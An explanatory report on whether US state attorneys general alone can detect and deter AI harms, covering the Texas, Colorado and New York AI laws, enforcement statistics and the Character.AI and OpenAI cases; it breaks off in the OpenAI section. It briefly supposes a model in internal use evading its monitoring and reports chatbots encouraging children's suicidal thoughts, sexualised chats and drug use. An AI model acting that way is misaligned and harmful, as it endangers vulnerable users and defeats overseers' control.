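# Can state attorneys general, without private lawsuits, detect and deter harms from AI systems?

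## What does it mean to leave enforcement to attorneys general?

A state attorney general is the chief legal officer of a US state, elected in most states. The office advises the state government, defends it in court and can sue companies in the state's name. American consumer protection relies heavily on that power to sue, and legislatures have now extended it to artificial intelligence. Texas, Colorado and New York have each passed an AI law that allows the attorney general, but not the people harmed, to sue a company. Lawyers call enforcement by a government body public enforcement, and they call it exclusive enforcement when a law reserves it for the attorney general alone.

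### From complaint to settlement

Every state has a consumer protection statute, which lawyers often call a UDAP statute, for "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable customer. Under the federal test, which many states follow, a practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that customers cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh. Neither word refers to any technology, so the statutes cover AI products without amendment. *Artificial Intelligence, Not Artificial Litigation*, a paper by Goldberg and Hansen for the Progressive Policy Institute, a Washington think tank, cites guidance on AI that the attorneys general of Massachusetts and Oregon issued in 2024. Under that guidance, a seller may not falsely advertise the quality of an AI system, supply a defective one, misrepresent how it performs, or deceive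 people with deepfakes (synthetic audio or video of real people).

A case often starts with a complaint from a member of the public. The attorney general's office can then send the company a civil investigative demand, a legal order to hand over documents and answer questions before anyone has filed a lawsuit. Private plaintiffs, who lack this power, must get documents through discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must hand over evidence to the other. They usually reach that stage only if their claim is specific enough to survive a motion to dismiss. Attorneys general therefore have a considerable advantage in investigating faults hidden in software.

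If the documents show a violation, some statutes require the attorney general to send the company a written notice and wait through a cure period, a set time in which the company can fix the violation and avoid a penalty. If the company does not fix it, the two sides may still settle, often through an assurance of voluntary compliance, in which the company promises certain conduct and in many cases pays money. If they do not settle, the attorney general sues for an injunction (a court order to stop) and civil penalties, which go to the state.

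A private right of action lets the person harmed sue under the law that contains it. Most states include one in their consumer protection statutes. Goldberg and Hansen oppose new ones for AI, but they grant that the original intention was often good, since it was to help consumers recover small, actual losses. Because such losses are rarely worth a lawyer's time individually, plaintiffs combine them in a class action, in which one or a few people sue on behalf of everyone affected by the same conduct. Some laws also let plaintiffs collect a fixed sum per violation without proving any loss, so a class of thousands claiming $1,000 each is a serious threat. Federal courts reduce that threat by requiring a concrete injury. The Supreme Court applied this rule to every member of a class in *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), but the rule does not bind state courts.

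A legislature can also divide enforcement between private plaintiffs and the attorney general. Governor Hochul of New York signed an amendment to the state's general consumer statute in March 2026. According to *Governor Hochul Signs Chapter Amendment to the New York FAIR Business Practices*, a note by the law firm Hinshaw, New Yorkers may now sue over deceptive acts, but only the attorney general may sue over unfair or abusive ones. If an algorithm injured customers without any false statement by its owner, only the attorney general would usually be able to sue under the statute.

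### The Texas design

The Texas Legislature's *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* has nearly every feature that recurs in these laws. The governor signed it on 22 June 2025 and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the bill history in Plural Policy's *HB 149* (2025). It bans a fairly short list of uses. Nobody may develop or deploy an AI system with the intent to incite suicide, violence or crime, or to discriminate unlawfully against a protected class, such as people of one race, sex or age group. Other bans cover certain sexual material, systems built solely to impair constitutional rights, and social scoring by government. Only the attorney general may enforce the act in court, and private plaintiffs cannot use a violation as the basis for a suit under any other law.

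The Texas attorney general must run an online portal for consumer complaints, and a complaint made there allows the office to issue a civil investigative demand. Tech Policy Press' *Texas Just Created a New Model for State AI Regulation* points out that one complaint is enough and that the office doesn't need to establish reasonable suspicion. The demand can cover the system's purpose, the type of data used to train it, its inputs and outputs, the metrics the company uses to judge performance, known limitations, and safeguards after release. For several of these items, the company only has to provide a "high-level description", but a final clause allows the office to demand any other documents reasonably necessary for the investigation.

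That power is generous, but there is an odd gap in who can use the portal. The act defines a consumer as a Texas resident acting in an individual or household context, and excludes anyone acting in a commercial or employment context. On a plain reading, a job applicant rejected by a hiring algorithm is not a consumer and so has no right to use the portal, even though the ban on intentional discrimination covers the algorithm. The attorney general would need some other way to start an investigation.

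An attorney general who concludes that a company has broken the act must tell it so in writing, name the provisions, and wait 60 days. No lawsuit can follow if the company uses that time to cure the violation and sends a written statement to that effect, with supporting documents and changes to its internal policies. A company that does not cure faces three scales of penalty:

| Type of violation | Civil penalty |
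| --- | --- |
| Curable, or a breach of the company's own cure statement | $10,000 to $12,000 per violation |
| Uncurable | $80,000 to $200,000 per violation |
| Continuing | $2,000 to $40,000 per day |

The act contains no rule for counting violations, so the maximum penalty depends on how a court counts them. Under the first scale, a court could impose at most $12,000 if it treated a screening tool that assessed 5,000 people as one curable violation, but up to $60 million if it counted each person as a separate violation.

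Companies also have strong defences. The court must presume that they used reasonable care unless the attorney general shows otherwise. A company escapes liability if somebody else put its system to the prohibited use, or if it discovered the violation through outside feedback or testing, including red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave). Discovery through an internal review also counts if the company substantially follows a recognised risk management framework. Rewarding companies for looking makes sense, since they can see what outsiders cannot. But the clause does not require a company to report the violation it found, or even to fix it.

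Intent is probably the hardest thing to prove. A practice has a disparate impact when it falls more heavily on one group, regardless of intent, and under the act such an impact is "not sufficient by itself to demonstrate an intent to discriminate". Yet much of the bias in software is unintended. A model trained on a firm's past hiring decisions, for example, will tend to reproduce their pattern. The bill's sponsors warned in their statement of intent, which the Texas Legislature printed with the bill, that unchecked systems "may inadvertently ... perpetuate bias", but the ban that passed does not cover inadvertent bias. Statistical evidence of a disparate impact could still help the attorney general's case, but it would have to be combined with other evidence, such as emails or design documents that reveal a purpose.

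### Colorado and New York

Colorado passed a broad law against algorithmic discrimination in 2024 and later postponed its start to June 2026. The AI developer xAI sued to block the law on 9 April 2026, according to the National Law Review. On 27 April the court barred enforcement until 14 days after it rules on xAI's request for a preliminary injunction, according to Proskauer's *What Colorado AI Law's Major Rewrite Means for Employers*. Lawmakers then replaced the law in two weeks, and the governor signed the new one, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, on 14 May. Its duties begin on 1 January 2027. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) describes the 2024 law as never implemented, so as of early December 2026 Colorado is enforcing neither version.

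The replacement mostly requires disclosure. A company must tell people when it uses an automated system that materially influences decisions about their jobs, housing, credit, insurance, education, health care or public benefits. If a decision goes against someone, the company must explain the system's role in plain language within 30 days. That person can ask to correct wrong data and, where commercially reasonable, to have a human reconsider the decision. Job applicants count as consumers, unlike in Texas.

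Both the original and rewritten versions of Colorado's AI law give the attorney general exclusive authority to enforce it, according to Ropes & Gray's *Colorado Scales Back AI Law with Targeted Implications for Health Care* (2026). Fines can reach $20,000 per violation, according to the National Law Review. Until 2030, the attorney general must give companies 60 days to fix a violation if a fix seems possible, unless they broke the law knowingly or repeatedly. From January 2028, the office must also report each year how many cases it filed and how many of these 60-day periods it offered, which will make Colorado's enforcement unusually easy to check. The legislature appropriated $46,190 for the law's first budget year, assuming the work needs 0.4 of a full-time position.

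People keep their existing legal remedies, so a rejected applicant can still sue under Colorado's anti-discrimination act. But she cannot sue over the failure to give her a notice that might have shown an algorithm was involved.

The attorney general also writes the detailed rules, and filed a first draft in August 2026, according to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* page. A cover letter to the October revision stated that enforcement would concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjust. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objected for the US Chamber of Commerce, the business federation, that this statement does not bind later decisions and leaves the key words undefined. The complaint is fair, and the Chamber's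 opponents could make it too, since people harmed by an ordinary, careless violation cannot tell from the letter whether the office will act.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act addresses a different danger, catastrophic risk from frontier models, meaning general-purpose models whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations. Its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, who must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and report serious safety incidents. The governor signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to the law-firm alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and the act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The final text, in the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026), lets the attorney general seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for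 each later one. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* gives the original figures as $10 million and $30 million. The act has no cure period and no private right of action. Incident reports go to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, which must consider passing them on to the attorney general but need not do so.

### Why legislators shut out private suits

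The usual objection to private suits is that they penalize businesses that did little or no harm. Governor Scott of Vermont vetoed a privacy bill with a limited private right of action in 2024 because it would make the state "more hostile than any other state to many businesses". Goldberg and Hansen argue that lawyers who earn their living from statutory penalties look for widespread technical violations, whether or not anyone was harmed, and that defendants settle because fighting costs more. Their main example is litigation under Illinois's biometric privacy law. They think AI would make this worse, because an error may be the fault of the system's developer, the business that deployed it or the person using it, and finding out which takes a long inquiry. They say an attorney general investigates before accusing and can then choose between a repair and a fine, while private lawyers "sue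 first and ask questions later". People with real injuries, they add, can already sue under older laws. To show that the gentler method works, they cite California's attorney general, who reported in 2021 that companies came into compliance in 75 percent of the cases where the office had sent a cure notice under the state's privacy law. That figure is evidence for cure notices, but it covers only companies whose violations the office had already found. Goldberg and Hansen would also limit penalties to malicious uses of AI that cause "specific, identifiable harm", which would exclude almost all unintended bias.

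The case against leaving enforcement to attorneys general alone is that each office has many other duties and an elected head, and can pursue only a fraction of the violations it hears about. It may pass over a case for lack of staff or for political reasons, and the victim cannot compel it to act. Penalties go to the state, so a person who lost a job or a loan may get nothing unless the settlement provides for it or an older law applies. Private lawyers have a financial reason to look for violations, a motive Goldberg and Hansen deplore, and discovery can expose a company's internal files. How much private suits have uncovered is an empirical question, but like the complaint portal, they depend on someone first suspecting a wrong.

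### Detection, deterrence and three kinds of harm

Detection means that the enforcer learns of a violation and gathers enough proof to act on it. Deterrence means that companies avoid violations because they expect to be penalised. The expected penalty links the two. It equals *p* × *F*, where *p* is the probability that a company is penalised and *F* is the size of the penalty. A company that cares only about money will break the rule whenever the gain exceeds the expected penalty. The Texas maximum for a single uncurable violation is $200,000, so at a 5 percent chance of being penalised, the expected penalty is $10,000.

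If a company is ready to fix a curable violation as soon as it receives notice, a cure period reduces *F* to zero, and the expected penalty is then zero too, however good the attorney general is at detection. The company has only delayed the cost of complying. Legal fees and bad publicity still deter somewhat, and in Colorado a knowing violator cannot rely on getting the 60-day cure period. Even so, a right to cure gives a calculating company little reason to comply before someone notices the violation.

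How high *p* can go depends largely on who can see the harm. Some AI harm is obvious to the victim. For example, parents may find messages in which a chatbot encouraged their child's suicidal thoughts, or a business may discover that the software it bought cannot do what the advertisement promised. These people may not know the cause, but they know something went wrong and can file a complaint about it.

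Other harms can be detected only by comparing many people's outcomes. Suppose an employer's screening tool selects 300 of 1,000 younger applicants for interview and 180 of 1,000 equally qualified older ones. At the younger applicants' rate, another 120 older applicants would have been interviewed. Each of the 820 rejected older applicants sees only her own refusal and can't tell whether she was one of the 120. She would learn from Colorado's notice that a system took part in the decision, but not how the other applicants fared.

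Other harms are visible only inside the company. A developer might skip a safety test that its published framework promises, or keep quiet after learning that a model in internal use had evaded its monitoring. People outside would have no evidence of this until an accident happened, and perhaps not even then. New York's act largely concerns conduct of this sort.

Opaque failures are harmful faults in an AI system that the people affected cannot recognise from their own experience. They include bias that shows only across many people and faults that show only inside the company. A complaint portal like the one in Texas will seldom reveal either kind, because the people affected do not know they have reason to complain.

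## How many cases do attorneys general bring, and which states bring them?

The fullest national count of privacy cases comes from the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy and research group that supports enforcement by attorneys general. Bernstein and Frascella (2025) compiled the count in *State Attorneys General & Privacy* from press releases, archived web pages and court documents, then asked all 56 offices (the states, the District of Columbia and five territories) whether anything was missing. They report 1,206 cases and settlements from 2020 to 2024. Of these, 564 concern data breaches, in which outsiders obtain personal data held by a company. Only 78 concern what EPIC calls data privacy, meaning a company's own collection or use of personal data without adequate consent.

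These totals count a case once for every state that joined it, so a single lawsuit by fifty states counts as fifty. Counting each case once leaves 222. Smalley's *State attorneys general stepping up privacy enforcement, watchdog finds* gives the larger figure without this explanation, so readers could easily think there were five times as many cases as there were. Bernstein and Frascella also give a stricter count, which merges separate cases against the same company over similar conduct.

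| Subject | Once per state | Once per case | Similar cases merged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Data breach | 564 | 66 | 63 |
| Antitrust | 247 | 15 | 8 |
| Unwanted calls and texts | 145 | 48 | 42 |
| Design of online platforms | 117 | 53 | 18 |
| Data privacy | 78 | 34 | 25 |
| Algorithms and automated systems | 55 | 6 | 6 |
| Total | 1,206 | 222 | 162 |

The merged count is probably the most useful for judging deterrence, because it comes closest to the number of times a company faced legal action over something new. It averages about 32 a year nationwide, and five a year for data privacy. Merging reduces the platform cases from 53 to 18, mainly because nineteen states separately sued TikTok over feeds they called addictive, and thirteen cases made similar claims against Meta.

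Attorneys general acting alone brought 181 of the 222 cases, or about two per office every three years. Another 39 were multistate cases, some with a federal agency as a partner. These involved 26 states each on average, so they account for most of the 1,206 state participations.

The EPIC count also leaves out investigations that an office never announced, suits against individuals (such as the District of Columbia's against Mark Zuckerberg), and cases by other state agencies, including California's separate privacy regulator. EPIC found one Massachusetts breach case too late to add it. The true number of cases is therefore somewhat higher than 222, and the number of companies that have received a private warning could be much higher.

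The six cases on algorithms and automated systems are the closest thing to a record of AI enforcement in those years. Fifty attorneys general settled with ACI, a payments company, over an automated error, which accounts for 50 of the 55 entries in the table. Pennsylvania acted against the credit bureau Equifax over a coding error that lowered people's credit scores. Massachusetts brought two cases over tenant screening, against Buildium and Tenant Turner. Vermont sued Clearview AI, a facial recognition company, lost over where it could sue, and filed again in 2025. Texas settled with Pieces Technologies, which sells AI software to hospitals. Only Clearview and Pieces sold what most people would now call AI. Including the cases against RealPage, whose algorithm allegedly helped landlords fix prices, would raise the total slightly, but EPIC files those under antitrust.

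### A law firm's tally to April 2026

The main source for more recent figures is Troutman Pepper Locke, a law firm that defends companies against attorneys general. Its *Privacy, Security and AI Enforcement Report* (2026) counts 307 "enforcement activities" from 2020 to April 2026. There were 31 in 2022, 65 in 2024, 99 in 2025 and 43 in the first four months of 2026. The firm projects about 130 for all of 2026, about four times the number in 2022.

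I would discount that growth, for several reasons.

The real growth is probably slower than Troutman's counts suggest. Troutman counts sweeps, published guidance and policy statements as activities, and only 259 of the 307 are investigations or actions. In 2026 the share is lower, at 27 of 43, and the other 16 include a statement by Oklahoma's attorney general about a federal request for voter data. The counts for the early years also look far too low. An earlier draft, Troutman's *Privacy, Security & AI Enforcement Report* (2026), gives seven activities for 2020, while Bernstein and Frascella list more than 30 cases for that year. Some of the rise since then must come from better record-keeping at the firm. The yearly figures also add up to 295, not 307.

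The projection multiplies four months by three. The draft's monthly figures show 38 activities from January to April 2025, so 2026 was running 13 percent ahead of the previous year. If that lead held, the full year would end at about 112. A firm that sells advice on handling attorneys general benefits if its clients expect a surge. But the increase is real, since EPIC's count of platform cases also rose, from two in 2022 to 16 in 2023 and 35 in 2024.

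AI accounts for 36 of the 307 activities, or 11.7 percent, including nine in 2024, 14 in 2025 and 12 in the first four months of 2026. Troutman calls AI the fastest-growing category, but eight of the 12 activities in 2026 are guidance, statements of priorities or letters, including a letter to Congress from 42 attorneys general. The other four are aimed at AI companies. Delaware and Pennsylvania each acted alone, California led a group of 36 states, and Kentucky led an action that Troutman lists with 57 states and territories, one more than the 56 offices EPIC contacted. None of the four had produced a payment by the end of April.

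### What Oregon and Connecticut report

National counts are based on cases that became public. Oregon and Connecticut also report on the complaints that come in before a case becomes public. Both states have a general privacy act that only the attorney general may enforce. Oregon's took effect in July 2024, and the Oregon Department of Justice's *Enforcement Report* (2025) describes how the attorney general's office handled the first year's complaints.

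| Stage | Number | What dropped out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Complaints through the online portal | 214 | |
| Complaints about the privacy act | 130 | 84 on other matters |
| Complaints about companies and data that the act covers | 91 | 39 on exempt bodies or data |
| Cure-letter matters opened and closed | 38 | Open matters, duplicates, no violation |

Oregon's cure letters give a company 30 days to fix a violation. The office closed 38 cure-letter matters, or 18 percent of all complaints and 42 percent of those the act covered. The office does not break down the rest. Some matters were still open and therefore confidential, and some complaints were about a business that someone else had already reported. In other cases, an informal inquiry showed that the company was already complying, or the company was too small for the act to apply. The report mentions no lawsuits or penalties.

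Most of the complaints came from people who had asked a company for something and failed to get it. Seventy-seven concerned the right to have data deleted, and 62 concerned data brokers, companies that trade in personal information. The Oregon Department of Justice's *OCPA Q1 Report* (2025) explains that staff turn such complaints into cure letters by checking the company's privacy notice for violations. This is a sensible way for a small staff to handle many complaints, but a privacy notice contains only what the company chose to publish about itself. The company can correct its notice in response to a letter without anyone in the office having examined what it does with the data.

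Complaints arrived steadily. Hunton's *Key Findings from Oregon's Consumer Privacy Act Report*, a law firm's summary, gives 110 for the first six months, which leaves 104 for the next six. The Oregon Department of Justice's *Quarterly Enforcement Report* (2025) continues the series to September 2025, when companies still had a right to fix violations before being sued. That right expired on 1 January 2026. Troutman gives the same date for an Oregon sweep on Global Privacy Control, a browser signal for opting out of data sales. Oregon can now sue without first warning the company, so the first-year figures are a poor guide to enforcement from 2026 on.

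Connecticut's act is a year older. The Connecticut Office of the Attorney General's *CTDPA Enforcement Report 2025* reports almost 70 new complaints under the act, 22 of them about companies or data that may be exempt. Another 60 or so complaints concerned data breaches. In the same year, companies notified the office of more than 1,830 breaches, up from about 800 in 2019. Staff review every notification, and in 2025 they sent warning letters to 63 companies that were slow to notify the office. The office reached its first settlement under the act two years after the act took effect. The settlement was with TicketNetwork, a ticket seller that received a cure notice in November 2023 and did not fix its privacy notice until December 2024.

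Breach notifications outnumber privacy complaints by 26 to one because state law requires companies to report breaches, usually within 60 days. Companies that misuse data without a breach have no such duty. The required reports give attorneys general leads, which partly explains why breaches are also the largest group among EPIC's 222 cases.

Complaint figures are a poor measure of how companies behave. Oregon received about five complaints for every 100,000 residents and Connecticut about two, although Oregon modelled its act partly on Connecticut's and many of the same companies operate in both states. Oregon's office attributes the number of complaints it received partly to a publicity campaign, which is the most likely reason for the difference.

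Comparable figures from other states are scarce. California announced sweeps of loyalty programmes in 2022, of mobile apps and large employers in 2023, and of streaming services in 2024. Bernstein and Frascella could not add these to their main count because the announcements named no companies. Colorado's annual reports on its AI law do not start until 2028.

### The missing denominator

These figures cannot be used to calculate *p*, the probability that a company that breaks the law is penalised, because nobody knows how many companies broke it. For example, the published record is consistent with 250 companies having done something as serious as the conduct in the 25 merged data privacy cases between 2020 and 2024, which would mean attorneys general caught 10 percent of them, but it is also consistent with 25,000, which would mean they caught 0.1 percent.

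Trends in case counts are just as hard to interpret. An increase could reflect more violations, more enforcement effort or more laws to enforce, and all three have plausibly increased since 2020. A state with few cases might have law-abiding companies or an inattentive attorney general.

It would help if attorneys general ran sweeps of randomly chosen companies and published the share that failed, much as the federal tax agency estimates unpaid tax partly by auditing a random sample of returns. This would work for privacy notices, which anybody can read, but much less well for biased hiring models, because the office would have to obtain and test every sampled company's model.

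### A few states do much of the work

Bernstein and Frascella list 212 public actions, including letters and investigations, that a state took on its own from 2020 to 2024. New York took 32, Texas 16, California and Indiana 13 each, Pennsylvania 12 and New Jersey 11. Those six states account for 46 percent of the total. At least ten states took none: Alabama, Alaska, Delaware, Hawaii, Maine, Maryland, Minnesota, North Dakota, Rhode Island and South Dakota.

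Population explains only part of this. Kansas has half as many people as Maryland or Minnesota, which have about six million each, and it took nine actions, including data breach cases against two nursing homes. Florida, with more than seven times the population of Kansas, took six. Budgets, staff and an office's preferred way of working also matter. Connecticut took only two actions alone but joined 50 with other states or federal agencies, and it has led several of the large breach investigations. Counting only solo actions therefore understates the work of one of the most experienced privacy offices in the country.

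Troutman credits each activity to the state that led it, which treats Connecticut more fairly. California comes first with 32, followed by New York with 26, North Carolina with 24 and Texas with 19. Connecticut, Oregon and West Virginia have 11 each. The top ten states led just over half of all activities. North Carolina would be far ahead of every other state if Troutman had not left out 37 robocall actions that it filed on a single day in August 2025. *Summary of 2025 State AG Privacy Enforcement Actions* (Engrav and Haberman, 2025), a narrower list from another defence firm, Perkins Coie, covers multistate cases and those of six states: California, Connecticut, Florida, Michigan, New York and Texas.

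This matters because a law with no private right of action depends on one office to enforce it. The states whose AI laws opened this discussion are relatively well placed. New York and Texas are among the most active in EPIC's data, and Colorado has brought eight solo actions, about twice the average for all 56 offices. If Maine or South Dakota copied the Texas act, enforcement would depend on an office with no recent public record of bringing a privacy case by itself. All ten states with no solo actions have joined multistate cases, which benefit their residents, but other states have little reason to help with a faulty screening tool that only local employers use.

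### What drives the choice of cases

Attorneys general who cannot pursue every case must choose among them, and in 43 states they are elected. In *Aggregate Litigation Goes Public* (2012), law professor Margaret Lemos argued that an attorney general's suit on behalf of residents has much the same weakness as a class action, because the lawyer's interests may differ from those of the people represented. The attorney general must also balance residents' competing interests, yet residents mostly lack the protections that courts give class members, such as notice and a chance to opt out. *For-Profit Public Enforcement* (2014), by Lemos and Max Minzner, argues that public enforcers have reason to pursue large sums even when the money goes to the state treasury, because a large figure is an easy way to show the public that they are succeeding.

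Both arguments imply that attorneys general will prefer cases that are easy to explain and likely to end in a visible win. EPIC's data allow a rough check, because a few attorneys general are appointed and so need publicity less. Among the states that appoint theirs, Alaska, Hawaii and Maine took no solo actions, Tennessee took one and New Hampshire two, but New Jersey took 11. Most of these states are small, which may also explain the low counts, so the pattern is at most suggestive.

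In *Federalism on Trial* (2015), the political scientist Paul Nolette described how attorneys general use coordinated lawsuits to make national policy, often through settlements that impose rules legislatures have not passed. Attorneys general divide most sharply by party when they sue the federal government. They work across party lines more often in cases against companies. For example, Bernstein and Frascella describe bipartisan coalitions behind the investigations of Meta and TikTok.

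Party still affects which attorneys general contact which companies. Some wrote to credit card companies to warn them against tracking firearm purchases, while others wrote to encourage them to continue, though the companies were doing the same thing in every state. Discrimination by software may divide the parties too. Three of the actions on automated systems invoked civil rights law: the two Massachusetts tenant screening cases and a New York letter to Madison Square Garden about facial recognition. Both states had Democratic attorneys general at the time. Three actions are too few to establish a pattern, but they suggest that whether an attorney general helps a rejected applicant could depend on party.

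A more recent example of possible electoral influence comes from Texas. From 17 to 26 February 2026, according to Troutman, the state took action against a maker of network equipment, a drone maker, a maker of security cameras, a fast-fashion retailer and a consumer electronics company. Ken Paxton, the attorney general, was running in the 3 March Republican primary for the US Senate. The timing suggests an electoral motive but doesn't prove one, and the cases may have merit either way. Texas was also very active against online platforms in 2024, when Paxton was not on the ballot.

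Companies also try to influence which cases attorneys general pursue. In *Lobbyists, Bearing Gifts, Pursue Attorneys General* (2014), Eric Lipton of the *New York Times* documented how lobbyists used campaign contributions and corporate-sponsored conferences to press attorneys general to drop investigations or settle on easier terms. Defence firms still advertise their access. Troutman tells companies in its 2026 report that lawyers with data and "personal relationships with regulators" can "materially influence the outcome" of an enforcement action. This is marketing, and nobody has measured how often it is true. A private plaintiff's lawyer can also be persuaded to settle cheaply, but another victim can usually still sue. If only the attorney general can enforce a law, a company that wins over the attorney general faces no other enforcer of that law in that state.

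Local industry could make an attorney general more or less likely to sue. An attorney general may hesitate to sue a large employer whose workers vote in the state, and a distant company is a safer target. But California, home to many of the largest technology companies, leads Troutman's list, and Texas's attorney general acted against Pieces Technologies, which is based in Dallas. These examples show that attorneys general sometimes act against local firms, but they don't show how many such cases attorneys general pass over.

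The mix of subjects may be a better guide to priorities than any single case. Troutman labels each activity with one or more topics, and 78 of the 307 concern children's data. Among the 36 on AI, 13 concern unfair or deceptive practices and 11 concern fraud or manipulation, while only four concern algorithmic bias and three concern model safety. Harm to children alarms voters of both parties, and parents complain about it, so one would expect elected officials to give it priority. But bias and unsafe models are much harder to detect from outside, so the low counts could reflect a lack of political interest, a lack of leads, or both.

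## How does a violation come to an attorney general's attention?

An attorney general needs leads to bring more cases over biased or unsafe AI. These come from customer complaints, company self-reports, sweeps, the office's own tests, journalists and researchers, whistleblowers, and private lawsuits. Each source reveals some harms and misses others, so an office's choice of sources strongly affects which harms it finds.

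### Complaints, company reports and sweeps

Complaints work best when customers can see that something went wrong, as most of those who complained in Oregon could. An investigation can also uncover problems that the complaint didn't mention. California's privacy regulator, which is separate from the attorney general's office, investigated the retailer Tractor Supply after one customer in Placerville complained, and fined it $1.35 million in September 2025. The investigators found that the company had also failed to tell job applicants about their privacy rights, which a shopper was unlikely to notice. But a complaint can lead to such a discovery only if the company has also done something wrong that a customer can see.

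Company reports can reveal faults that only the company can see, if a law requires the report. Breach notices are the main example. In 2020 an intruder copied data from Blackbaud, which sells software to charities, schools and hospitals. The people in those files had no way to know, and the attorneys general learned of the breach because Blackbaud and its customers had to give notice. In 2023 the company paid $49.5 million to 49 states and the District of Columbia. An attorney general's office still has to check what companies report, because it can be wrong. In its first notice, Blackbaud told customers that the intruder had not reached bank details or Social Security numbers, and its own staff learned within days that this was untrue.

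AI developers must now make a few reports of this sort. California has required large developers to report critical safety incidents since January 2026, and New York will do so from 2027, but in both states the reports go to an agency other than the attorney general's office. Neither duty covers a biased hiring tool. Colorado's 2024 law, which never took effect, would have required companies to tell the attorney general within 90 days of discovering that a system had discriminated. This is probably the most useful reporting duty any state has written for harm that becomes visible only when many people's outcomes are compared.

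In a sweep, an attorney general's office checks companies without waiting for a complaint or report. California's attorney general announced a sweep of streaming services in January 2024, and in October 2025 the streaming company Sling TV settled for $530,000. Sling had directed customers who wanted to stop the sale of their data to use cookie settings that did not stop it. Anyone with an account could have discovered this, but few customers would have checked, and fewer would have known that the law required something better. Sweeps are good at finding violations that are visible to a product's users. They reveal little about a model's error rates for different groups or about a skipped safety test, unless the office also demands internal records from every company it checks.

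### Journalists, researchers and whistleblowers

Some of the best leads on hidden conduct have come from reporters. In March 2024 Kashmir Hill of the *New York Times* described a driver whose car insurance had risen by 21 percent. The 258-page file he requested from LexisNexis, a data broker, listed more than 600 trips in his Chevrolet. General Motors had been passing on data about how its customers drove, and stopped within weeks of the article. Texas opened an investigation of carmakers in June and sued General Motors in August.

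The driver had noticed only a higher price, and he found the cause because federal law entitled him to see his file. Someone rejected by a hiring model usually has no similar file to request.

Researchers can also find harm that is visible only by comparing many people's outcomes, if those outcomes are public. Mortgage lenders must publish data on their applications, and in 2021 the news site The Markup used those data to estimate that lenders were 80 percent more likely to reject Black applicants than similar white ones. Employers publish nothing comparable about the people they turn down, so an outside researcher who suspects that a screening tool discriminates has little to analyse.

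Leaked documents are another source. In August 2025 Reuters published parts of an internal Meta rulebook for chatbots, and eleven days later 44 attorneys general wrote to a dozen AI companies. According to the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Demands Companies End Predatory AI Interactions with Kids* (2025), the documents showed that Meta had allowed its chatbots to flirt and act out romantic scenes with children, some only eight years old. The West Virginia Attorney General's *Attorney General McCuskey joins coalition demanding companies end predatory AI interactions* presents the letter as a response to those revelations. Only an insider could have shown that Meta approved such conversations as policy, because a parent checking a child's phone could have found only the conversation itself.

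Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, did the same on a larger scale in 2021. She copied thousands of pages of internal documents, including company research that found Instagram made some teenage girls feel worse about their bodies. The *Wall Street Journal* published the main findings that September. In November a group of attorneys general announced an investigation of Instagram, which led to the multistate case against Meta.

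Apart from compulsory reports, whistleblowers are the main way an attorney general's office can learn of a fault visible only inside a company. They could also reveal bias, if the company had measured it. But employees can leak only what someone inside has noticed, and an office cannot plan on anyone coming forward.

### Character.AI, from a private lawsuit to bankruptcy

Character Technologies runs Character.AI, a service on which users talk to chatbots that play characters, from cartoon figures to supposed therapists. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) traces investigations by several states, including Illinois, to a wrongful death lawsuit in 2024.

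- **28 February 2024.** Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, dies by suicide after months of conversations with a Character.AI chatbot.
- **22 October 2024.** His mother, Megan Garcia, sues the company in federal court. She alleges that its chatbots drew him into an emotionally and sexually exploitative relationship and reinforced his suicidal thoughts.
- **December 2024.** Two Texas families sue. Within days, the Texas attorney general announces an investigation of Character.AI and 14 other companies.
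- **May 2025.** A federal judge allows most of Garcia's claims to go ahead.
- **October 2025.** The company announces that it will bar users under 18 from open-ended chats.
- **7 January 2026.** Court filings show that the company has agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families.
- **8 January 2026.** Kentucky becomes the first state to sue. Its complaint describes two children's suicides, and both families had already sued.
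- **14 October 2026.** With Character Technologies in bankruptcy, 40 attorneys general file a notice in the proceedings.

Kentucky thus sued more than 14 months after Garcia did, by which time the company had restricted minors' access and was settling with families. Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* describes the complaint as a template that other states could adapt to their own consumer and privacy laws. It may serve that purpose, but it came too late to prevent the harm to children that it alleges.

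The states' own investigation identified possible privacy violations as well as the dangers to children, and the notice concerns everyone whose private conversations the company holds. Many of those conversations are about mental health or relationships, and a buyer could acquire them along with the business, so the 40 attorneys general want protections for the data in any sale. They also point out that a buyer could reverse the company's restrictions on minors, which were voluntary. The Minnesota Attorney General's *Attorney General Ellison asks court to protect children and consumers* (2026) lists further conduct, including chatbots that encouraged children to use illegal drugs and to hide content from their parents. A family suing over one death would have less reason to pursue most of this. Texas, which was among the first to investigate, is not one of the 40.

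The Garcia case is good evidence that attorneys general rely on private lawsuits for leads, but weaker evidence that every new AI statute needs a private right of action. Garcia sued mainly under ordinary law on negligence, defective products and wrongful death, and an AI statute that only the attorney general can enforce would generally leave such claims alone. The case also concerns harm that a parent could recognise, since Garcia could read her son's messages. An older applicant whom a biased model screened out has no such evidence to show a lawyer.

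### Eight states and ChatGPT

The states' cases against OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, began in much the same way. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT, sued the company in August 2025. On 1 June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue. Its filing uses Raine's death to illustrate the danger to minors, according to the ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO*.

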